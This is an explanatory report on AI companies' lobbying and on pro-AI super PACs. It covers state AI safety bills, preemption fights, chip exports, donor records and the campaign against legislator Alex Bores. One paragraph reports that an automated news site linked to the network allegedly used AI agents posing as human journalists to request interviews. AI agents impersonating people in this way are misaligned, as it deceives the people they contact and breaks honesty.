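| Safety standards | Anthropic | Anthropic wanted the government to test models for national security risks; OpenAI proposed voluntary reviews |
| Chip exports | Anthropic, Nvidia | Anthropic wanted tighter controls; Nvidia wanted looser ones |
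| State AI laws | Anthropic, as AI provisions in the budget bill | OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state rules; Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on them |
| Data centres and energy | Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia | Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted much more generating capacity |
| Copyright | Anthropic, OpenAI | OpenAI wanted the right to train on copyrighted work |

Anthropic and OpenAI made similar requests for more electricity. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new capacity for AI by 2027. In October, OpenAI (2025) complained to the same office that the United States had added only 51 gigawatts the year before, far less than China, and asked for 100 gigawatts a year. OpenAI had also proposed five-gigawatt data centres to the White House, according to Legis1.

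The AI companies' main opponents on copyright were outside the industry. In a March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the government to protect AI developers' ability to learn from copyrighted material. Record labels and film studios also lobbied on copyright. The labels' trade association spent $1.9 million on lobbying across all issues in the second quarter of 2025, about three times as much as OpenAI.

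Government purchasing became a larger subject of lobbying in 2026. An outside firm had already lobbied for Anthropic on procurement standards, according to Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*. After its dispute with the Pentagon began, Anthropic listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and the Pentagon's "acceptable use policy", which covers how the military may use a model. Meta's priorities changed less. In the second quarter of 2026, its lobbyists focused on children's safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, according to Axios.

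### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports

Nvidia and Anthropic both reported lobbying on the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. They took opposite positions, though their filings don't make this clear. Anthropic publicly backed the rule and asked the government to strengthen parts of it, while Nvidia condemned it. In May 2025, Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling. The Trump administration dropped the rule that month.

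The GAIN AI Act split the industry again. It would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying the bill tried "to solve a problem that does not exist", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft and Amazon backed it. Both companies buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have had priority over buyers in the embargoed countries. Anthropic's report doesn't state a position on the bill, but the company's long campaign for tighter controls suggests it supported the bill.

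Congress left the measure out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls this a major win for the company. But the White House also opposed the measure, so Nvidia's lobbying may have mattered less than the headline suggests, unless it also influenced the White House. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times that year. Trump loosened the limits on chip sales to China in July and again in December.

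The dispute continued into 2026. Nvidia (2026) and Anthropic reported lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia contacted Congress, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council. One of its lobbyists had been legislative director to Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the House committee that oversees export controls.

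### The fight over preempting state laws

OpenAI asked for preemption before Congress took it up. In its March 2025 submission, it proposed giving companies relief from state AI rules if they volunteered their models for federal review. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said the US AI Safety Institute could manage the arrangement and offer liability protections, including preemption, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The proposal did not include binding federal rules to replace the state laws.

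The House went further in May 2025, when it put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The Senate replaced the ban with a funding condition that, as Minkin describes it, made states choose between regulating AI and receiving broadband funding.

OpenAI and Google pushed for the provision, according to the Washington Examiner, arguing that differing state laws would create legal uncertainty and stifle innovation. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state-level regulation for a similar reason, though that alone does not show that they sought this particular ban. Anthropic opposed the provision, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year moratorium too blunt in a New York Times article that June. The company also reported lobbying on the bill's AI provisions.

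On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since even the ban's leading supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. He did so after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a deal they had made on a five-year version. Only Senator Thom Tillis voted to keep the ban.

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. In November Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On December 3 Huang told members of Congress that differing state rules would hold AI back, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. By then the attempt was failing. The final bill gave Nvidia what it wanted on chips but contained no preemption, so state AI laws remained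 in place.

Lobbying reports are almost no help in tracing this attempt. OpenAI named no bill for that quarter, and Anthropic listed neither the defence bill nor preemption. Huang is on record with a general argument against differing state laws, but he may not have asked for any specific text.

Trump acted without Congress on December 11, 2025, issuing an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order didn't cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that. OpenAI had acknowledged in March, in a footnote noticed by the National Law Review, that preempting state laws would need an act of Congress.

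The order directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. It also called for a bill to set a national standard that would leave in place state laws on subjects such as child safety.

Companies can challenge a state law under the "dormant commerce clause", a constitutional doctrine that limits how much states may burden interstate trade. A court may have to weigh that burden against the law's local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Evidence Gap* argues that courts lack the evidence to do this well and that the Commerce Department's review could help supply it. The firm has therefore said publicly how the order could help its case against state laws.

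Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that top White House officials and Republican aides regularly call the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. These accounts, from current and former aides, are good evidence of access, but they don't establish what McCune asked for in December or whether the firm helped write the order.

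In 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation. Blackburn, who had worried about sweeping preemption, welcomed the framework and promised to work on a bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act, which would set nationwide rules. WLF (2026), the blog of a free-market legal foundation, described the draft as the latest attempt at preemption and argued that any such law would need votes from both parties. A year after the Senate vote, Congress had still not passed a preemption law.

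Meanwhile, OpenAI began to lobby state by state for laws it would accept. Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*, which cites Politico. If enough states pass similar laws, companies will get something close to a national standard without Congress.

### What happened to the three state bills

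Companies had already tried to reshape bills in California and New York. The table gives the terms of SB 1047 as the California legislature passed it, and of the other two bills as they became law.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025, with agreed amendments |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
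| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None required | None required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI told the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, because they could be liable for what others did with the models.

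In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature, offering to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It asked him to drop a proposed state agency for advanced models, and to bar the state from suing developers over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. In August Wiener removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm. He also lowered the standard of care that developers had to meet. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this.

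These letters make Anthropic the clearest documented case of a company obtaining specific changes to an AI safety bill, and several of those changes weakened the bill. Anthropic's defenders could argue that the changes made the bill more workable and that the company came closer to supporting it than its rivals did. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. Politico (2026) reported that he acted partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists.

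SB 53, Wiener's second bill, relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower version, which lets state officials accept a federal standard in place of California's rules for reporting incidents.

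An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final votes. Industry pressure is a plausible reason, but that is an inference. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both California bills. Calvin had a stake in the dispute, and OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. OpenAI's letter partly supports his claim, because its proposal would have let developers avoid some of California's requirements.

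New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly criticised it as too broad and said its fines could hurt smaller companies. Its sponsor, the assembly member Alex Bores, replied that the bill covered only the largest developers.

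The bill then went to Governor Kathy Hochul, who could negotiate changes with its sponsors before signing. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The timing suggests the company was interested in these negotiations, but the registration doesn't show what it asked for. Calvin says OpenAI pressed Hochul to bring the law close to California's.

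Hochul did so in December, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The final law dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and repeated their calls for a federal law.

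Bores's original bill also required developers to have an outside auditor check their safety plans. Bores says industry refused to accept this. He was on one side of the negotiation, but the outcome is consistent with his account. Neither New York nor California requires an independent audit of whether a developer follows its published safety plan.

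## How Leading the Future and Meta's super PACs were funded and organised

While companies argued over the wording of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, some of their investors and executives were preparing to spend money on lawmakers' elections. They copied a method the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024.

### Fairshake, the crypto model

Fairshake is a super PAC funded by crypto companies and investors. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how the industry builds up a very large fund, uses it against candidates who oppose the regulation it wants, and supports allies and possible allies in both parties. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars this way on the 2024 elections.

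Fairshake's targets included two prominent Democrats. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost to Adam Schiff, and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*. Neither result proves that the money was decisive, and Brown was defending a seat in a state that Trump won by about 11 points. But other politicians could see that both had lost and that Fairshake could afford to spend heavily against other candidates.

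Leading the Future shares several people with Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, is also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors and is the largest known donor to Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped launch Fairshake. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane held talks with Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist, before Leading the Future began. News Times (2026) describes OpenAI's policy chief as "reportedly involved in conceiving the group".

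Critics doubt that the crypto method suits AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the rival network Public First, told the news site NOTUS that everyone has a view on AI, so its backers can't count on "a complacent public". Carson has an interest in saying so, but Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, also argues that the method doesn't work for AI. Polling gives the argument some support. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area.

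### The launch in August 2025

Leading the Future launched publicly on August 25, 2025, as a $100 million network, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). Its named backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Lonsdale co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir.

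The network launched eight weeks after the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and politicians who support such policies. Its leaders, Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, complained of a "patchwork of regulation". The network has since said it wants a national regulatory framework for AI, which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

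Leading the Future planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, using campaign donations and digital advertising at state and national level. By the end of January 2026, its super PACs had entered only two congressional races. They supported Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer in Texas, and opposed Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, in New York.

NBC News reported in October 2025 that the network's launch had irritated the White House, under a headline that included the words "slap in the face". The Wall Street Journal, however, expected the network to take mostly the same positions as David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto. Likely reasons for the irritation are the network's plan to help Democrats as well as Republicans and Vlasto's past work for Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats. Moffatt has a Republican background. He was a digital director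 for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and his consulting firm counts the Republican National Committee as a client.

Sacks later backed a separate group, Innovation Council Action. It planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

### One fund and two party arms

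The main super PAC, also called Leading the Future, raises most of the money and passes it on. It had made no independent expenditures of its own by June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Two affiliated super PACs buy most of the advertising, Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. The main super PAC sent each of them $5 million in December 2025, $5 million in February 2026 and $10 million in the second quarter of 2026.

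This split lets the network tell voters in each party what they want to hear. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". Another advertisement from the AI super PACs called Gober, in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". A Utah voter would have to look up Think Big's donors to connect it to the group helping Gober.

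The network has supported the two parties unequally. The figures below for independent expenditures in the 2026 elections come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, where the researcher Molly White tracks the network's spending.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50 percent |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | 28 percent |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22 percent |
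| Opposing Republicans | $0 | 0 percent |

The network used all of the $8.2 million it spent against Democrats to oppose Bores. He was the only candidate it attacked, though it supported candidates in both parties. This was a narrower use of Fairshake's method than the launch announcement suggested.

Think Big's endorsements are not limited to politicians who oppose regulation. Sludge (2026) found that it had endorsed Yvette Clarke, a New York congresswoman who has proposed new rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit. She proposed these rules as federal law, so they do not conflict with the network's demand for national rules. She was also a sitting member of Congress, and supporting incumbents is an easy way to build goodwill with lawmakers.

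The network has also added smaller committees. In March 2026 the main super PAC gave $3 million to a state-level committee, American Mission Florida. Another super PAC, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres and began advertising only in mid-October 2026. It spent $2.51 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Its filings up to the end of September showed no income, so voters saw its advertisements before it had named a donor. American Mission also spent money on Graham, and Stan (2026) reports the result in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

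### Build American AI

Build American AI, run by Nathan Leamer, is the network's advocacy nonprofit. It tries to influence public opinion and Congress, while the super PACs focus on elections. It can still name candidates in its advertising, usually without revealing its donors.

Its main demand is a "uniform national approach", as quoted by Gizmodo. According to Common Dreams, the nonprofit opposes state AI rules and urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 framework, which would preempt state laws. Leading the Future says it favours sensible rules to protect children and privacy. Because the nonprofit opposes state rules, the two positions are compatible only if Congress passes those protections.

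Build American AI's other theme is China. Wired reported in May 2026 that the group was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. Such posts have an advantage over television advertising because viewers may take them for the influencer's own opinion. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, describes a broader effort by industry-backed groups to change how voters think about AI regulation.

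Some of the network's reported methods were less open. In June 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, linked Build American AI to a set of fake social media accounts. One, called JonathanDoomer, posed as an AI critic and posted pro-China views and memes promoting violence to stop AI. Politico later called it a strawman for the arguments the network thought its opponents were making. In its reply, Build American AI did not deny the link but said the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy.

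In April, the publication Model Republic linked Leading the Future to The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site that allegedly used AI agents posing as human journalists to request interviews. The site's articles closely matched the network's policy aims, but this is weaker evidence of control than a payment would be.

The public record shows little about who pays for this work. The main super PAC reported giving Build American AI $500,000 in October 2025 and nothing more through March 2026. NOTUS seems to put the gift at $5 million, but the filing lists $500,000. Gizmodo describes the campaign as costing millions, so most of the money probably came from donors the nonprofit does not have to name.

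### The donors in FEC records

The network's super PACs get almost all their money from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Leading the Future, the main super PAC, first had to name its donors in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on January 30, five months after the launch. The table combines that report with the next quarter's report and the gifts that NOTUS and Citation Needed list for the party arms.

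| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16Z Capital Management | $25 million | August 22, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| A16Z Capital Management | $25 million | February 11, 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 | October 21, 2025 | Think Big |
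| Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | By December 31, 2025 | American Mission |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | August 22, 2025 | Leading the Future |

These gifts add up to $75.85 million. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave about two-thirds of that, the Brockmans about one-third, and everyone else together about 1 percent. The launch press release, as quoted by Piper, described "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". Perplexity is the only company among the disclosed donors that makes AI products, and it gave the least.

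The management company of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's firm made the payments that news reports often describe as personal gifts of $25 million from each founder. The filings attribute half of each payment to each founder because election law divides a partnership's gift among its partners. Lonsdale's gift likewise came from Lonsdale Enterprises and not from Palantir, although critics often describe the network as backed by Palantir's leaders.

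Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave as an individual. The filing lists OpenAI as his employer but not as a donor. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the launch. By June 2026, according to News Times, the large AI companies were stressing that they were independent of the political groups.

OpenAI gave no company money to Leading the Future, so "OpenAI's super PAC" is a misleading name. But the company was not entirely separate from the project, because Lehane took part in the early talks while working there. Wired has also reported that Lehane advised Brockman on his political spending. OpenAI's rival Anthropic contributed more directly, giving $20 million of company money to Public First's advocacy nonprofit.

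### Pledges, receipts, cash and spending

Published totals for Leading the Future range from $37.6 million to more than $140 million, largely because some count money pledged while others count money received, held or spent. The network's own totals also include its nonprofit and other groups that do not report to the FEC.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | The network, August 2025 | Pledges |
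| $125 million | The network, January 2026 | Money it said all its groups raised in 2025 |
| $70 million | The network, January 2026 | Cash it said all its groups held |
| $50.3 million | FEC report for 2025 | Receipts of the main super PAC, including $210,579 in bank interest |
| $50.8 million | Bloomberg Government | Money raised by the super PACs in 2025 |
| $49.6 million | Bloomberg Government | Cash held by the super PACs at the start of 2026 |
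| More than $140 million | The network, April 2026 | Money it said all its groups had raised to date |
| $37.6 million | Citation Needed | Independent expenditures in the 2026 elections |

When the network went public, its main super PAC had received only a quarter of the original $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz had given $25 million and Perplexity $100,000 three days earlier. The Brockmans contributed in September, and Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million the following February.

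Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports $50.8 million. That figure includes $50.1 million in gifts to the main super PAC in 2025 and Conway's and Lonsdale's gifts to the party arms, for a total of $50.85 million.

The $125 million figure is much harder to check. It exceeds the disclosed gifts by about $74 million, some of which may have gone to Build American AI or to state committees. But the network said it had $70 million in cash, so if it had received $125 million, it must have spent $55 million in little more than four months. The three super PACs account for only about $1.5 million of that. The nonprofit and any state committees would have had to spend the other $53 million or so, far more than the cost of the campaign Gizmodo described.

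Unpaid pledges are a likelier explanation for at least part of the gap. In April 2026 the network raised its claimed total by about $15 million, to "more than $140 million", but Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March shows $25 million in new gifts. If the January total had counted only money already received, the April total should have been at least $150 million. The smaller increase would fit if the January total already included some of Andreessen Horowitz's second payment. "More than $140 million" could also mean $150 million, but a group advertising its strength would probably have used the higher number.

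News Times reports that the network counts $100 million tied to Andreessen Horowitz. FEC records and Follow the Crypto, which tracks the firm's political gifts, both show $50 million. The other $50 million could be a promised donation or a gift to the nonprofit. Campaign Legal Center, which criticizes the network and campaigns for stricter election-money rules, repeated the network's claim that it had raised $125 million.

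The independent tracker Citation Needed puts the network's combined receipts at $80.8 million, but it has almost certainly counted a $5 million transfer twice. Its total is almost exactly $5 million more than the donors it lists gave, and it includes $5.5 million for Think Big, $5 million of which came from the main super PAC.

The large gifts seem to have stopped after February 2026. The main super PAC had $51.1 million at the end of March. It then sent $20 million to its party arms and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so it cannot have received much new money from April to June. Citation Needed still puts the super PAC's total receipts at $75.1 million, the same as its gifts up to March.

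In late October 2026, days before the election, the network reported $34 million in unspent cash across its committees, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. That equals about 45 percent of all disclosed gifts.

Wider totals for "AI money" combine funding for opposing sides of the regulation debate. Campaign Legal Center's September 2026 study counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, but this includes Anthropic's donations to groups that want more regulation, so it is not a total for the campaign against regulation alone.

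### The complaint about payments to new companies

On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were hiding whom they paid. According to the center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), each super PAC had sent almost all of its spending through a single new company.

| Super PAC | Company it paid | Amount | Share of its spending |
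|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Over $6.4 million | 96.8 percent |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | Over $4.1 million | 94.4 percent |

The figures come from Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. The two companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began to spend millions on advertising. Both are Delaware companies that list mail centres as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Campaign Legal Center argues that companies with no public presence could not have supplied so many kinds of services themselves and must have passed the work to established firms. It says the law requires a committee to name those firms when it pays them through a shell company.

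The payment records are strong evidence that someone else did the work, but they do not show why the super PACs arranged it this way. Campaign Legal Center suggests two possible reasons. The suppliers may not have wanted the public to know they worked for opponents of AI regulation. Political consultants also usually work for one party, so some may have wanted to hide their work for a network that supports both.

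Outsiders also need the suppliers' names to check whether a super PAC is illegally coordinating its spending with a candidate. If one firm works for both, it can pass campaign plans between them, which may make the spending coordinated. The complaint does not accuse the network of coordination.

The main super PAC's own filings show that in 2025 it paid about 72 percent of its running costs to one consulting firm, Prusik Partners, for services that included management, legal fees and website work. But it separately named its law firm, its compliance consultants and a pollster that it paid $89,000.

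The practice continued after the complaint. Bot Mutiny reports that Sledge found the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies by late October 2026, and that Leading the Future did not respond to his request for comment. Campaign Legal Center also filed similar complaints outside the AI industry, against Lead Left, a super PAC that advertised in Democratic primaries, and against the campaign of Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas.

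### Meta's committees

Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California). Both spend the company's money on state elections. Meta was not a disclosed donor to Leading the Future.

Meta confirmed the California committee in August 2025 and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars supporting pro-AI candidates there, according to Particle News. By June 2026, it was also funding super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and backing another with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

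The source of Meta's money is clearer than that of Leading the Future's. Meta's committees spend corporate funds, so the company is answerable for whom they support, but it is unclear how far the Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future serve OpenAI, where Greg Brockman is an executive. Meta can also choose candidates without other donors' agreement, which matters because it lobbies on children's online safety and privacy as well as AI.

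Meta's focus on the states fits with Congress's failure to preempt state AI laws, which left those laws in force. Leading the Future spent an average of about $750,000 on each of the 50 races it entered, most of them for Congress. State legislative campaigns usually cost much less, so the same amount can dominate spending in a state race.

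## The campaigns against state legislators who wrote AI safety bills

Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, was the only candidate Leading the Future attacked in the 2026 federal elections, and he lost his primary for Congress. Attacking one politician can deter other legislators from writing AI safety bills if they conclude that doing so could end their careers.

### How unspent money can influence politicians

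Interest groups seem to spend very little on politics for what they get. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) gives the example of the American sugar industry. Government protection was worth more than $1 billion to sugar producers in 1998, but the industry gave only $2.8 million in political contributions over the whole two-year election cycle.

Chamon and Kaplan argue that groups also influence politicians with money they never spend. Older theories treated a contribution as a deal between a group and the candidate who receives the money, but Chamon and Kaplan also consider the candidate's opponent. A group can tell a candidate that it will help her if she supports its policy and help her opponent if she doesn't. In their model, a dollar for the opponent loses her as many votes as a dollar of her own would win, so the threat is worth as much to the group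 as a gift of the same size, and the group spends nothing on it if she gives in.

Suppose a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates, and would have given $10,000 to her opponent if she had refused to support its policy. Chamon and Kaplan calculate that this wins as much support from her as a $12,000 gift alone would, although public records show only the $2,000.

In the model, a group gives money to a candidate only if her chance of winning is above 1/2 + 1/(2θ), where θ is how much the group values its policy relative to how much voters dislike it. If θ is 5, the cut-off is 60 percent. With that value, when both candidates have between a 40 and a 60 percent chance, each fears that the group will fund the other, so both support its policy and it pays neither. In a lopsided race, the underdog's promises are worth little, so the group concentrates on the favourite, giving her money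 as well as threatening to fund her opponent.

Chamon and Kaplan tested these predictions on US House elections from 1984 to 1990. As they expected, groups that gave to both parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race and gave mostly to likely winners. This evidence is indirect because successful threats are seldom recorded.

Legal limits on contributions also limit how much a PAC can threaten to give. Eleven sugar PACs held at least $10,000 in reserve, the most each could give one candidate over a primary and a general election. If all eleven had threatened every House winner with that sum, the threats would have totaled $48 million, 40 times what the industry's PACs gave to House candidates. Chamon and Kaplan point out that independent expenditures have no such limit. A super PAC with $100 million can credibly threaten to spend $10 million in any one race, though it can't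 spend that much in every race at once.

The model leaves out two things that mattered in New York. It has only one interest group, so nobody helps a threatened candidate. Its candidates also know exactly what the group will do, so they give in and the group never has to carry out its threat. Real politicians may suspect a bluff, and a group may have to attack one of them before the others believe it.

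### A worked example

A hypothetical state legislator who plans to run for Congress is deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill. The numbers in this example are invented. She cares enough about the bill to accept a drop of 5 percentage points in her chance of winning. An attack by a super PAC would normally lower that chance by 30 points. The expected drop from sponsoring the bill is the probability of an attack multiplied by the drop an attack would cause.

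| What she believes | Chance of an attack | Loss from an attack | Expected cost | Does she sponsor the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The super PAC is probably bluffing | 10% | 30 points | 3 points | Yes |
| The super PAC has just beaten another sponsor | 25% | 30 points | 7.5 points | No |
| An attack would also win her some voters | 25% | 12 points | 3 points | Yes |
| An ally would pay to answer the attack | 25% | 10 points | 2.5 points | Yes |

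In the second row, the super PAC stops her without spending any money on her race. It paid for one attack in another race, and any legislator who heard about that attack may now make the same calculation.

In the last two rows of the table, the threat fails because the attack does less damage. Brad Carson, who co-founded the rival network Public First, hoped to bring about the outcome in the last row. He told NOTUS in January 2026 (*The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*) that candidates should not have to fear "the Death Star" turning up to destroy them for raising AI policy. Like the attacker, an ally such as Public First can influence legislators only if they believe in advance that it will step in.

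Each sponsor's risk also depends on how many others there are. Suppose the super PAC can afford four attacks and picks its targets at random. If 40 legislators sponsor AI safety bills, each faces a 10 percent chance of an attack, and all of them go ahead. If only eight do, each faces a 50 percent chance and an expected loss of 15 points, so none of them goes ahead. The break-even point is 24 sponsors. The same budget can therefore stop every bill or none, depending on how many others legislators expect to sponsor bills.

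### The announcement of November 17, 2025

Bores (2026) writes in *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, that he learned of the attack by phone on November 16, as he was getting ready to celebrate his wedding anniversary. The next morning, Leading the Future's two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, named him as the group's first target.

They accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, a reprint of a CNBC report. They called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race, and repeated the network's call for a single national framework. About three weeks later, according to Bores, the network said it would spend at least $10 million.

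Bores has often said that the network's founders publicly promised to "make an example" of him. The phrase does not appear in the statements Newsio quotes, and it is Bores and his supporters who attribute it to the network. But Moffatt and Vlasto did name the bill as their reason, so any legislator who read the announcement could see why the network had attacked Bores.

Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the RAISE Act when the threat against Bores was announced, so it could have pressured her as well as legislators. In December, while also under pressure from OpenAI's lobbying and President Trump's executive order, she signed a weaker version. There is no evidence that the threat affected her decision.

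Leading the Future accepted the weaker version of the bill, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, but it kept attacking Bores and called his views extreme. Almost all of its spending against him came after Hochul had signed the bill, too late to change it, so the most likely aims were to keep him out of Congress or to warn other politicians.

Bores answered within hours. He pointed to his master's degree in computer science and his years in the tech industry, and said that people who feared regulation by someone who understood their business were "telling on themselves". The same morning he used the attack to ask for donations on X. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, said that day that the attacks had strengthened his reputation, though it was far too early to know.

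In January, Bores told NOTUS that the $100 million was like a venture capital investment for the network's backers, because their returns could be trillions of dollars. In an article for The Nation a week before the vote, he predicted that his defeat would have a "chilling effect" in every statehouse and congressional office. He also wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI, but he didn't name them. If he was right, the threat was affecting campaigns before anyone had voted. Bores also had a reason to present his race as a test case, since donors give more readily to one than to an ordinary primary campaign.

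### What the advertisements were about

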